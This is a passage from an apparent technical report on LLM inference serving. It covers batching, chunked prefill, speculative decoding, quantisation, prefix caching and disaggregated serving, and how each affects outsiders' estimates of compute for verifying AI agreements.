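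Throughput depends on which requests are batched together as well as on how many. Rathi and colleagues sent 800 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, in eight groups of 100, with the requests in each group sharing a 10,000-token opening. Running each group as its own batch gave nearly twice the throughput of larger mixed batches. When requests share text, the GPU can reuse cache entries that are still in its small on-chip memory, so it fetches less from main memory than the formula above implies. In a batch of 500, a single request with a different opening cut throughput by almost half. Batches of 25 also had low throughput, even with a shared opening, because they left too much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

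### Throughput against response time

Larger batches slow each user's answer. In the table above, going from 1 to 171 requests multiplies total throughput by 96 but cuts the speed for each user from 68 to 38 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measures this trade-off on many chips in a benchmark called InferenceMAX, later renamed InferenceX. A GPU costs about the same per hour however many users share it, so faster answers cost more per token (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025, *InferenceMAX*).

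Measured curves are steeper than the ideal one. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. Adding requests can also reduce throughput. In SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, an eight-GPU AMD server ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters. Going from 1 to 256 requests raised throughput from 59 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU. At 512 requests, throughput fell to 1,814, and each user received only 5.6 tokens per second.

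Some operators choose the fast, inefficient end of the curve for ordinary commercial reasons, even though their GPUs then do very little arithmetic. TileRT, an engine that Xiaomi and Z.ai use for their premium fast services, combines all the small programs of decode into one that runs continuously. It reached 494 tokens per second for a single user of the GLM-5 model on eight B200 GPUs, 3.6 times the best conventional result at the same precision. The version that SemiAnalysis tested accepts only one request at a time on each decode server. Generating each token requires reading about 42 GB of weights at 8 bits, which implies about 42 billion active parameters and, at 494 tokens per second, an MFU of roughly 0.1%.

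### Chunked prefill

Continuous batching introduced delays in answers already in progress when a long prompt arrived. Orca and early versions of vLLM ran the prefill of a new request as soon as memory was free, and paused the other answers until the prefill finished. Agrawal and colleagues call this a generation stall, and saw stalls of several seconds on a 34-billion-parameter model running on two A100 GPUs with long scientific articles as prompts.

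*SARATHI* (2023) introduced a remedy called chunked prefill, which Agrawal and colleagues developed further in their Sarathi-Serve system. The engine limits the number of tokens it processes per step. It first includes one token for each request in decode, then fills the remaining space with part of a waiting prompt. The engine has to read the weights for the decode tokens anyway, and the prompt tokens use arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, the matrix operations for a single decode token took nearly as long as those for 128 prompt tokens.

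In the running example, suppose 128 requests are in decode when an 8,000-token prompt arrives. A step with decode alone takes 23.4 milliseconds. Processing the whole prompt at once takes at least 0.57 seconds, during which each of the 128 users misses about 24 tokens. If each step is limited to 512 tokens, it handles 128 decode tokens and 384 prompt tokens. Arithmetic speed now limits each step, which takes 36.5 milliseconds. The prompt is finished after 21 steps, or 0.76 seconds, and the other users keep receiving tokens, at 27 per second instead of 43. The new user waits longer for the first token, but the GPUs complete the work sooner, because running the prefill and then 21 ordinary decode steps would take 1.06 seconds.

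Agrawal and colleagues measured capacity as the highest request rate at which delays stay within set targets. Sarathi-Serve's capacity was 2.6 times vLLM's for Mistral-7B on one A100 and up to 3.7 times for the 34-billion-parameter model on two A100s. It was up to 5.6 times for Falcon-180B, which they split by layers across eight GPUs. In that setup, equal-sized steps also reduced the time that groups of GPUs spent waiting for each other. These gains depend on the delay targets, so the GPUs would not necessarily produce 5.6 times as many tokens without those targets.

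Whether an engine chunks long prompts can depend on a default that the operator never checks. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) ran older versions of vLLM and SGLang on the same L4 GPU with the same model. SGLang chunked prompts by default on any GPU with less than 25 GB of memory. vLLM did so only when the operator allowed texts longer than 32,768 tokens, so by default only SGLang chunked prompts in this test. With default settings, SGLang sustained up to 1.94 requests per second and vLLM 1.40. Turning chunking on in vLLM closed 78% of the capacity gap at the load where the gap had been largest. vLLM's current design chunks by default wherever possible.

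The same experiment shows a weakness of response times as evidence of compute use. With chunking on in both engines, throughput at that load differed by only 4.6%, but vLLM's median time to first token was still 12.3 times SGLang's. vLLM was slightly too slow to keep up with new requests, so its queue kept growing, and a longer test would have shown a larger ratio. Near full load, time to first token depends much more on the queue than on the computation.

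Chunked prefill also makes the two phases harder for anyone monitoring the chip to tell apart. A busy server that doesn't use it alternates between long stretches of dense arithmetic and stretches of memory reading. Chunked prefill mixes the two in most steps, so counters averaged over a second should vary less.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle to speed up a single answer, whereas batching uses it to serve other users. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model processes all of them in one step, as it would a prompt. The engine accepts the proposals up to the first one that the large model rejects, then adds one token from the large model. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has the same probability distribution as if the large model had worked alone. Drafts can also come from short sequences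 copied from earlier text, as *FactorSpec* (2026) notes, or from extra modules that some models contain for predicting several tokens ahead.

Suppose the engine drafts k tokens per step and the large model accepts each with probability a, provided it accepted the ones before. The chance that it accepts at least the first two is a², and so on, so the expected output is

tokens per step = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

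With a = 0.7 and k = 4, this comes to 2.77 tokens. The large model processes five positions (the latest token and the four drafts), which takes 706 billion FLOP. A draft model with a billion parameters adds about 8 billion. Dividing the total by 2.77 gives 257 billion FLOP per output token, 1.8 times the usual 141 billion.

The time per token still falls. With one request on the two H200s, the large model's step still takes 14.8 milliseconds, because reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic for five tokens. Reading the draft model four times adds 0.8 milliseconds. The maximum speed rises from 68 to about 178 tokens per second. MFU calculated from the output is 1.3%, but the chips perform operations at 2.3% of their peak rate, because nearly half of those operations go into drafting and rejected tokens.

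At 171 requests, little arithmetic capacity is idle. Checking 855 positions takes 61 milliseconds instead of 26, and throughput rises only from 6,500 to about 7,700 tokens per second. At an acceptance rate of 0.57, it would fall to about 6,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the point where speculation stops helping at about 64 requests. That point is higher under the ideal limits used here, but real engines reach only part of the peak arithmetic rate and so run out of spare capacity sooner. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found the same pattern on AMD GPUs, where speculation helped at high speeds per user and hurt at high throughput.

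An outsider can't correct for this with a fixed factor. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several methods in vLLM and found that the number of accepted tokens varies markedly with the request, the dataset and the position in the answer. The number also depends on the quality of the software. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that a one-line correction to a numerical scale raised the acceptance rate from 0.57 to 0.70 in one run. With four drafted tokens per step, this would cut the operations per output token from 2.3 to 1.8 times the usual number without changing the text or the bill. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most leading laboratories already used multi-token prediction, the variant with extra modules, in production.

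Speculation also makes a fast answer weaker evidence of a small model. NVIDIA ran Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same architecture as the model in the running example, on one H200 with 8-bit weights and a single request. Without a draft model, it generated 51 tokens per second, against a bandwidth limit of 68. With a 1-billion-parameter draft model, it generated 182 tokens per second. An 8-billion-parameter draft model takes longer to run, so the speed with that one was 134. Someone who divided the H200's bandwidth by 182 tokens per second would conclude that the model had at most 26 GB of weights, when it actually had about 71 GB.

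### Lower-precision weights

Engines can also store the weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantisation. The number of multiplications per token stays the same, but each step reads fewer bytes and more memory is free for the KV cache. Whether the arithmetic also uses fewer bits depends on the program that multiplies the numbers.

In weight-only quantisation, the GPU expands each weight to 16 bits before multiplying. Marlin, the program that Han and Qu tested, reads 4-bit weights and expands them during the matrix multiplication, so the operations are still 16-bit. Other methods also reduce the precision of activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights multiply, so the GPU can use faster low-precision units. For the B200, SemiAnalysis lists dense peaks of 2,250 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, 4,500 at 8 bits and 9,000 at 4 bits. The H200's peak also doubles from 16 to 8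 bits.

Calculating MFU requires the peak rate for the operations the chip actually performs. The table applies this to the running example. The KV cache is still at 16 bits, and memory is the limit in every row.

| Weights | Arithmetic | Requests that fit | Tokens/s | Peak of both GPUs | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 171 | 6,500 | 1,978 teraFLOP/s | 46% |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 279 | 10,600 | 1,978 teraFLOP/s | 75% |
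| 8-bit | 8-bit | 279 | 10,600 | about 3,960 teraFLOP/s | 38% |

The last two rows have the same token rate and number of operations, but their MFUs differ by a factor of two. To choose between them, an outsider has to know both the format of the model file and which program does the multiplication. A software update can change that program without changing the weights. For example, SGLang first ran DeepSeek-V4's experts with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, then added an option that uses 4 bits for both, with negligible effect on accuracy according to PyTorch.

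Quantisation doesn't always increase speed. Han and Qu found that 4-bit weights ran slower than 16-bit ones when a simpler program expanded them separately for each multiplication. With Marlin, 4-bit weights ran 1.36 times as fast as 16-bit weights in the same engine at a large batch size, and the gain shrank as more requests shared each reading of the weights.

### What benchmarks measure

Few published measurements use the running example's exact set-up. In the forum thread *Llama 3.3 70B very slow*, a vLLM user with two H200s and unquantised weights reports about 40 tokens per second for a single request. That is 59% of the ideal 68 and less than the user had expected.

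NVIDIA's *Overview* gives full-load results for an 8-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B on two H200s, served with TensorRT-LLM, the company's own serving engine. The system produced 2,582 output tokens per second per GPU with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, and 537 with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024.

The GPUs did nearly as much arithmetic in the second test as in the first, although the second figure is only a fifth as large. Counting both input and output, each GPU processed about 5,160 tokens per second in the first test, which had one input token per output token, and about 4,830 in the second, which had eight. At 141 billion FLOP per token, these rates correspond to 37% and 34% of the H200's 8-bit peak. The longer texts in the second test also require more attention arithmetic, which closes most of the gap. Estimating the second test's computation from output tokens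 alone would understate it by a factor of nine.

Benchmarks also differ in which tokens they count. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* lists 3,310 tokens per second per H200 for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, when each user receives 38 tokens per second. That figure must include input tokens, because about 32 requests were running at once and all users together received only about 1,200 output tokens per second. Counting output alone, each H200 produced around 400 tokens per second, somewhat below NVIDIA's 537 at full load. When each user receives 78 tokens per second, the same benchmark lists 1,864 tokens per second per chip.

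### Gains from software on fixed hardware

A measurement of tokens per GPU also goes out of date quickly. The table lists gains that engineers reported without changing the chip. The first three rows are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026.

| Hardware and model | Period | Gain in tokens per GPU | Compared at | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April to June 2026 | 1.7× | 50 tokens/s per user | |
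| GB300, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April to June 2026 | 5× | about 50 tokens/s per user | Speculative decoding added |
| MI355X, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 to 21 May 2026 | 11 to 14× | 10 to 20 tokens/s per user | |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1 | six months | 2.7× | MLPerf server test | |
| gpt-oss-120b on NVIDIA GPUs | launch to October 2025 | up to 5× | 100 tokens/s per user | More requests in flight |

Shan and colleagues report the B200 result as a rise from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. They assign each GPU a fixed 2.17 kilowatts rather than measuring power, so the figures correspond to about 650 and 1,085 tokens per second per GPU. The GB300 result from PyTorch compares an early version without speculative decoding with a later one that has it. When neither version used speculative decoding, the gain was 2.1 times at 40 tokens per second per user. NVIDIA itself claims the 2.7-fold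 gain on the industry benchmark MLPerf, as reported in The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. NVIDIA attributes part of the fivefold gain for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to running more requests at once than the earlier tests allowed.

SemiAnalysis also advertises a 110-fold gain for the MI355X in 26 days. That figure starts from an 8-bit version that barely worked, producing 2.4 tokens per second for each user. The table's figure of 11 to 14 times is more useful because it compares 4-bit versions at equal speeds, though it also starts from immature software. Most of the improvement came from replacing slow general-purpose programs with ones written for the chip.

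Han and Qu show how easily such comparisons mix several causes. Replacing a basic inference program with vLLM and a quantised model made their system 10.6 times as fast in a production-style comparison. When both systems chose tokens and batched requests the same way, the new one was 2.58 times as fast. The engine contributed a factor of 1.90, and the quantised weights and their multiplication program contributed a factor of 1.36.

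Better scheduling and faster programs produce more tokens per chip-hour but leave the operations required per token almost unchanged. Estimates of computation based on token counts therefore remain valid, but a rate for converting chip-hours into tokens that was right in April could be several times too low by June. Peak arithmetic rates are not a reliable basis for this conversion either. In May 2026, the B200 produced about five times as many tokens per second as the MI355X with the same model, precision and engine, although the MI355X has the same memory bandwidth and a 12% higher peak.

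## Prefix caching: input tokens that are never recomputed

Prefix caching reduces the number of operations per input token, which better scheduling and faster programs do not. When a prompt begins with text that the engine has already processed, the engine reuses the stored KV cache and computes only the rest, but the customer's token count stays the same. Such repetition is common. A chatbot resends the whole conversation with every new message, and a business may put the same instructions at the start of thousands of requests. A coding agent, which works on a programming task by calling tools such as a file editor, resends its entire history after each tool call.

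### Finding a match

The keys and values of a token depend on every token before it, so the engine can reuse them only if all the earlier text is identical. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the engine checks this. The engine gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. When a request arrives, the engine calculates the hashes of the prompt's blocks in order and looks them up until one is missing. It then enters the matching blocks in the request's block table and runs prefill only on the remaining tokens.

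The cache reuses only full blocks. With 64-token blocks, a prompt that shares its first 9,000 tokens with an earlier one reuses 140 blocks, or 8,960 tokens. A difference near the start prevents much more reuse. If a prompt opens with the current time, nothing after the time can match.

SGLang's method, RadixAttention, keeps the cached text in a radix tree, where requests with the same opening share a branch until they diverge. It compares prompts token by token, so it can find matches that end inside a block, but the comparison takes more time on the host processor.

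### What one request saves

Suppose a user in the running example sends a 10,000-token prompt whose first 9,000 tokens are cached, and gets a 500-token answer. The token count is 10,500, but only 1,500 tokens, one seventh of the total, pass through the model's weights. The compute spent on attention falls by a smaller fraction, because the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, cached or not.

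| TeraFLOP | Nothing cached | 9,000 tokens cached |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, prompt | 1,410 | 141 |
| Weights, answer | 71 | 71 |
| Attention, prompt | 131 | 25 |
| Attention, answer | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 1,625 | 250 |

Someone who multiplied 10,500 tokens by 141 billion FLOP would get 1,480 teraFLOP, nearly six times the real figure.

If the request has the two H200s to itself, the cache reduces its time much less than its arithmetic. At the ideal limits, prefill falls from 0.78 to 0.08 seconds, but decode still takes 7.5 seconds because every step reads the weights and the keys and values of the whole text. The request finishes only 8% sooner, though it needs 85% less arithmetic. A busy server can use the freed arithmetic capacity for other users' prompts.

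### Grouping requests by prefix

Shared text also takes up less memory. The 113 GB of cache space holds 33 requests of this length. If all requests have the same first 9,000 tokens, the engine stores those tokens once and about 270 requests fit.

Even though the shared text is stored only once, an ordinary attention program fetches it separately for each request, so a decode step for 268 requests would take 108 milliseconds and produce about 2,500 tokens per second. If the GPUs fetched the shared text only once per step, the step would take 26 milliseconds and throughput would be about 10,000 tokens per second. Real throughput depends on how often the GPU can read the shared text from its on-chip memory.

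Rathi and colleagues built FEATHER, a scheduler that uses the advantage of smaller batches whose requests share an opening. It picks the waiting request that shares the most text with the current batch, and learns from measured throughput when to stop adding requests. With shared openings of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, FEATHER reached 2 to 10 times the throughput of existing schedulers. But when answers were very short, prefill took up most of the time and one large mixed batch was fastest.

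Searching for shared text can take a lot of time. In a test with 2,000 requests, the host processor spent 31% and 52% of the run selecting requests under SGLang's two prefix-aware policies, while the GPU waited. Both policies still finished sooner than vLLM, which took requests in order of arrival. Batches with a single shared opening had higher throughput than mixed batches, but the utilisation of the matrix units was almost the same for both, so chip counters give an outsider little help in telling them apart.

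### Eviction, routing and storage tiers

After a request finishes, its blocks stay in memory until the engine needs the space. vLLM overwrites the least recently used blocks first. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared 14 eviction rules on more than 20 billion tokens of traffic from two public inference services and found that most did no better than this one. Reuse comes mainly from the next turn of the same conversation or agent task. In one of the two traces, the median gap between turns was 8.2 seconds, so recent use is a good predictor of further use.

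The same study shows that equal hit rates can save different amounts of computation, because tokens later in a text take more computation to recompute. In the running example, 8,000 tokens at the start of a text take about 1,200 teraFLOP, but 8,000 tokens that follow 64,000 cached ones take about 2,550. Liu and colleagues designed an eviction rule that favours keeping the blocks that take more computation to recompute. On an H200, it cut the average time to first token by 20% compared with the standard rule, but raised the median from 112 to 171 milliseconds because it gave up many matches that each saved little computation.

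The machine that handles a request must also be able to access the cached match. If a service runs 16 copies of a model with separate caches and assigns requests at random, a follow-up message reaches the copy that cached its conversation only one time in 16. Cache-aware routers therefore favor the machine that holds the match, although very long sessions can then overload some machines. The match may also be in another region. *KVCompass* (2026) assigned the conversations in six production traces to 16 simulated North American regions and found that, depending on the trace, 10 to 78% of the reusable prefixes were cached only in another region when a request arrived.

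Operators can extend the cache beyond GPU memory. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mooncake, LMCache and SGLang's HiCache all use three tiers: GPU memory, the host computer's memory and solid-state disks. New blocks go to host memory first and move to disk when host memory fills up.

Researchers disagree about whether the disk tier is worthwhile, apparently because they study different workloads rather than because their measurements conflict. Liu and colleagues consider it unnecessary for most services, since most reused blocks are in use for less than 30 minutes. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that for business requests at Alibaba Cloud, a cache twice the size of GPU memory came close to the ideal hit rate. Huang and colleagues consider disks essential for coding agents. In a trace of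 Anthropic's Claude Code, requests average 219,000 tokens. At the running example's 0.33 MB per token, each session would take 72 GB, so a few dozen sessions could fill the host's memory as well.

Having the text on disk doesn't guarantee that the engine will use it. Huang and colleagues replayed the Claude Code trace on B200 GPUs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An unlimited cache would have supplied 98.3% of the input, but under load, Mooncake and two other systems supplied 71.1%. When many loads from disk compete for buffer space in Mooncake, it abandons some of them, and the GPU recomputes text that is already on disk. The researchers' system, FlatCake, writes each long session to one continuous stretch of disk and supplied 91.6%. For the same requests, the GPUs therefore had to compute 3.4 times as much of the input with Mooncake (28.9%) as with FlatCake (8.4%).

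### Hit rates in production

The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens whose KV cache the engine reuses. Published figures cover chatbots, programs that call a model automatically, and coding agents. For coding agents, *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex over about eight months. The last column of the table shows how far someone who counts all input tokens would overestimate the number the engine processes.

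| Workload | Source | Hit rate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Mooncake trace | Huang and colleagues | 37%, unlimited cache | 1.6× |
| Business requests, Alibaba Cloud | Wang and colleagues | 54%, unlimited cache | 2.2× |
| Chat, Alibaba Cloud | Wang and colleagues | 62%, unlimited cache | 2.6× |
| Claude Code, replayed under load | Huang and colleagues | 71 to 92%, measured | 3.5 to 12× |
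| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | Zhu and colleagues | 95.7%, as reported by the providers | 23× |
| Claude Code, same trace as the replay | Huang and colleagues | 98.3%, unlimited cache | 59× |

The figures for an unlimited cache are upper bounds that real services don't reach. The Alibaba traces date from December 2024 and February 2025, before coding agents made up much of the traffic. The 43 developers' logs record what the providers reported, but such a small group is unlikely to be typical of all customers.

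Those logs contain 54.9 billion input tokens, of which the providers computed 2.3 billion, and 0.19 billion output tokens. Multiplying all the tokens by a fixed number of operations would overstate the work done with the weights by a factor of 22. Counting attention reduces the overestimate. The median model call has about 119,000 cached tokens before its new ones. With that much context, Llama-3.1-70B would need 312 billion FLOP of attention for each new token, on top of 141 billion for the weights. If every computed token had that much context, the overestimate would be a factor of about 7.

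How long the operator keeps idle sessions matters as much as the type of workload. In the logs, misses began to appear after five minutes without activity, and after an hour almost every request missed. Zhu and colleagues calculated hit rates for other time limits, assuming that a session stays entirely in the cache until the limit and is then entirely removed. A one-minute limit gives a hit rate of 85.4%, and a one-hour limit gives 98.6%. With the one-minute limit, the operator would compute about ten times as many input tokens for the same conversations but need a seventh as much storage for idle sessions.

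### PrefixBench-H100

*PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of caching under controlled conditions. The tests ran vLLM and TensorRT-LLM on one H100 with 94 GB of memory, mostly with the 7.6-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B. Each prompt began with an opening shared with other prompts and continued with unique text. With openings of 8,192 tokens and one request at a time, both engines took about 92% of the input from the cache. Caching cut the median time to first token from 345 to 53 milliseconds in vLLM and from 306 to 58 milliseconds in TensorRT-LLM.

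The benefit almost disappeared when the openings no longer fitted in memory. With 128 different openings, totaling about a million tokens, the hit rate was 68.2%, which was close to the maximum possible when each opening appeared only about three times. When the researchers limited the cache to 56,320 tokens, the hit rate fell to 3.6% in both engines, and the time to first token was almost as long as with caching switched off. The running example's cache could hold about 42 such openings if it held nothing else.

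Energy use changed much less than the number of tokens computed. With long shared openings, caching reduced average power in vLLM by about 9%, from 286 to 259 watts. Energy per request fell by 24% in vLLM, from 443 to 337 joules, and by 20% in TensorRT-LLM, from 496 to 399. Shewale and colleagues report savings of 24 to 31%, but the 31% is relative to the energy used with caching on. The savings are probably so modest because caching doesn't shorten decode.

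### What a customer can see

Anthropic and OpenAI report the number of cached input tokens with each response, and charge about a tenth of the normal input price for them. A customer can use these numbers to correct a token count for input that was not recomputed. Zhu and colleagues inferred from them that Claude models and GPT-5.5 mostly process an answer a second time when it returns as part of the next prompt, whereas GPT-5.4 mostly reuses the KV cache from decode.

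Spending is a poor guide to computation, even with the discount on cached tokens. At list prices, 59.5% of the cost of the developers' sessions was for cached tokens, which the provider did not recompute. Newly computed input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%.

The reported numbers come from the operator, who could reuse a cache without declaring it. Response times offer a partial check, because the first output token usually arrives sooner when the prompt is in the cache. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a statistical test to compare response times for new prompts with those for prompts they had just sent, which should be in the cache. Without caching, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. They also varied which account sent a prompt first to find out whether users shared a cache.

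In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven shared the cache among all users, so an attacker could have learned from a fast response that somebody else had recently sent the same prompt. The test did not detect caching at DeepSeek, which does cache prompts, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider computes every prompt from scratch.

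At least five providers made changes after the audit. Engines now also offer ways to separate users. In vLLM, a request can include a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's hash, so that only requests with the same salt can match. This closes the timing channel between users but also prevents some reuse. Customers can still time repeats of their own prompts.

Timing reveals the saving from prefix caching best when the service is lightly loaded. In PrefixBench-H100, vLLM took about 85% of the input from the cache whether requests came one at a time or in bursts of 32. But the median time to first token rose from 42 milliseconds with single requests to 759 with bursts, which is longer than an idle server took on an uncached prompt twice the length. Loading the cache from disk also hides the saving. When Huang and colleagues ran Mooncake under high load, the average wait for the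 first token was 12.3 seconds, of which computation took only 2.

### Why the fleet's hit rate stays hidden

A customer's own hit rate is weak evidence of the rate across the operator's whole fleet. Wang and colleagues found that hits between different users were rare at Alibaba Cloud, and that 19% of chat users and 4% of business customers accounted for more than 90% of the hits in each group. An individual rate therefore mainly reflects that customer's habits, and a survey that misses a few heavy users could be far off. Probing a shared cache with popular prompts doesn't reveal the fleet's rate either, because it shows that a text is present but not how often other people use it.

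An unknown hit rate makes an outsider's estimate of compute very uncertain. If an operator processes a trillion input tokens a day with the running example's model, its GPUs would compute 630 billion of them at a hit rate of 37%, but only 43 billion at 95.7%. Some operators publish their hit rate, as DeepSeek has done. Others can read it from their engines. vLLM, for example, counts both the tokens it looks up in the cache and the ones it finds there. But a verifier would have to trust the software that reports the rate.

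## Splitting a request across machines: what happens to network traffic

Even with chunked prefill, a long prompt slows other users' answers, because prefill and decode share the same GPUs. Many operators now avoid this with disaggregated serving, in which separate machines run prefill and decode, and the prefill machines send the KV cache to the decode machines. This adds a lot of network traffic. In the running example, an 8,000-token prompt is about 32 KB of text, but its KV cache is 2.6 GB.

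### Separate machines for prefill and decode

*Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) proposed the split because decode leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle even with good batching, so it can run on cheaper chips. The design sends the KV cache over InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, and the paper reports 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. The transfer adds less than about 0.8% to the time of an average request, according to the *Splitwise* poster.

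Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured in *DistServe* how much prefill and decode interfere when they share a GPU. They served a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100, with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers, and set targets for both the time to first token and the time between tokens. A GPU that ran both phases could meet the targets for 90% of requests only up to 1.6 requests per second. A GPU that ran only prefill reached 5.6, and one that ran only decode reached 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU should therefore handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU that runs both phases.

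In chat tests on a cluster of 32 A100s, DistServe sustained 2 to 4.6 times the request rate of vLLM and 1.6 to 7.4 times that of DeepSpeed-MII, an engine that chunks long prompts. These gains depend on the delay targets, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that chunked prefill on shared GPUs may be better when only total throughput matters.

In *Beyond the Buzz*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations and found that disaggregation helped most with long prompts and short answers, and with models above about 10 billion parameters. In mid-2025 they described its adoption at scale as limited. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls disaggregation the standard architecture for large-scale serving. Moonshot has an interest in that view because it developed Mooncake, an early disaggregated system, but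 vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Dynamo have also adopted the approach.

Mooncake runs Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mooncake*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A scheduler picks a prefill machine and a decode machine.
2. The prefill machine loads any matching KV cache from a pool that spans the host memory of many machines.
3. It computes the rest of the prompt, and sends each layer's keys and values to the decode machine while it works on the next layer.
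4. The decode machine loads the complete cache onto its GPUs and adds the request to its batch.

The KV cache doesn't always travel between servers. Zhong and colleagues had only a 25 Gb/s network between servers, so they put matching layers of the prefill and decode copies of the model in the same server, where the cache moved over NVLink. Someone monitoring only the cables between servers would have missed the transfer.

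### How much KV cache crosses the network

The traffic from prefill to decode follows from two numbers:

KV traffic = prompt tokens processed per second × KV bytes per token

Suppose the two H200s in the running example run only prefill and process 8,000 tokens per second, which uses 57% of their peak arithmetic rate. At 327,680 bytes per token, they produce 2.6 GB of KV cache per second. Older models produced far more per token. Zhong and colleagues give 1.13 GB for a 512-token prompt on OPT-66B, which is nearly seven times as much per token as in the running example because OPT has no grouped-query attention.

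*Prefill-as-a-Service* reports measurements for eight H200s running SGLang. The table converts some of them to gigabytes per second.

| Model | Type | 1,000-token prompts | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Full attention | 0.62 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Full attention | 0.52 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

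In these two hybrid models, only one layer in four or one in eight stores keys and values for the whole text, while the others keep a state of fixed size. For the full-attention models, traffic is low with short prompts because short prompts leave much of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity idle. Traffic falls again with very long prompts because the arithmetic of attention grows faster than the cache.

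This traffic could help an outsider estimate computation. Dividing 2.6 GB/s by 0.33 MB per token gives 8,000 prompt tokens per second, without the operator's token counts. But the outsider has to know the cache size per token, which halves if the operator switches to an 8-bit cache. Remote caching also makes traffic a less reliable measure of computation. If 9,000 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt come from another machine's memory, 2.9 GB crosses the network for tokens that no GPU has to compute.

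### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models can create heavy traffic within each phase as well. If every GPU held all the experts, they would take up much of its memory, and each expert would process too few tokens per step to make reading its weights efficient. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds only some of the experts, and many GPUs pool their requests. In every expert layer, a GPU sends each token's activations to the GPUs that hold the selected experts, and these send their results back. *LLMServingSim 2.0* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists expert parallelism among the usual techniques in large serving systems.

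Suppose a model has 60 expert layers, represents each token by 7,000 numbers and uses eight experts per token. If each number takes one byte on the way to the experts and two on the way back, a token causes 60 × 7,000 × 8 × 3 bytes, or about 10 MB, of traffic. That is 30 times the size of the token's KV cache in the running example. Traffic between servers is lower when several of the selected experts are on the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) discusses how network hardware influences which experts are selected.

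Operators therefore try to keep such a group of GPUs on their fastest links. In Mitra and colleagues' simulations of DeepSeek-R1, the best configurations consistently used expert parallelism among GPUs joined by NVLink, and larger NVLink groups performed better. Dense models split across several GPUs need fast links too. The two H200s in the running example exchange partial results twice per layer, which comes to about 2.6 MB per token in each direction.

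### A bandwidth cap to prevent large training runs

In large training runs, many copies of a model usually work in parallel on different data. After each step they have to combine their gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust every weight. Copies that serve users don't need to do this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* bases a proposal on this difference. Chips would have fast links within a group, called a pod, but only a very slow link to anything outside it. The verifier would check the network equipment using inspectors and security cameras, and so would not need to see code, weights or data.

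The proposal derives an example limit from Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. The gradients take about 812 GB at two bytes each, and a training step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive 131 GB/s. For inference, the proposal estimates that a pod reads 40,000 prompt tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so each token needs 17 bits and the text amounts to 85 KB/s. The training traffic is 1.5 million times as large.

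Some training methods require much less communication, so the proposal allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13 MB/s. It then sets the limit at about a hundredth of that, 125 KB/s (1 megabit per second), which is still enough to carry the text. Loading the model into a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows full speed, for instance once every 48 hours.

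### The July 2026 experiment

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each, joined by 100-gigabit Ethernet. For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model across both servers. For inference, they generated text with Llama 2 70B in vLLM, and images and short videos with other models.

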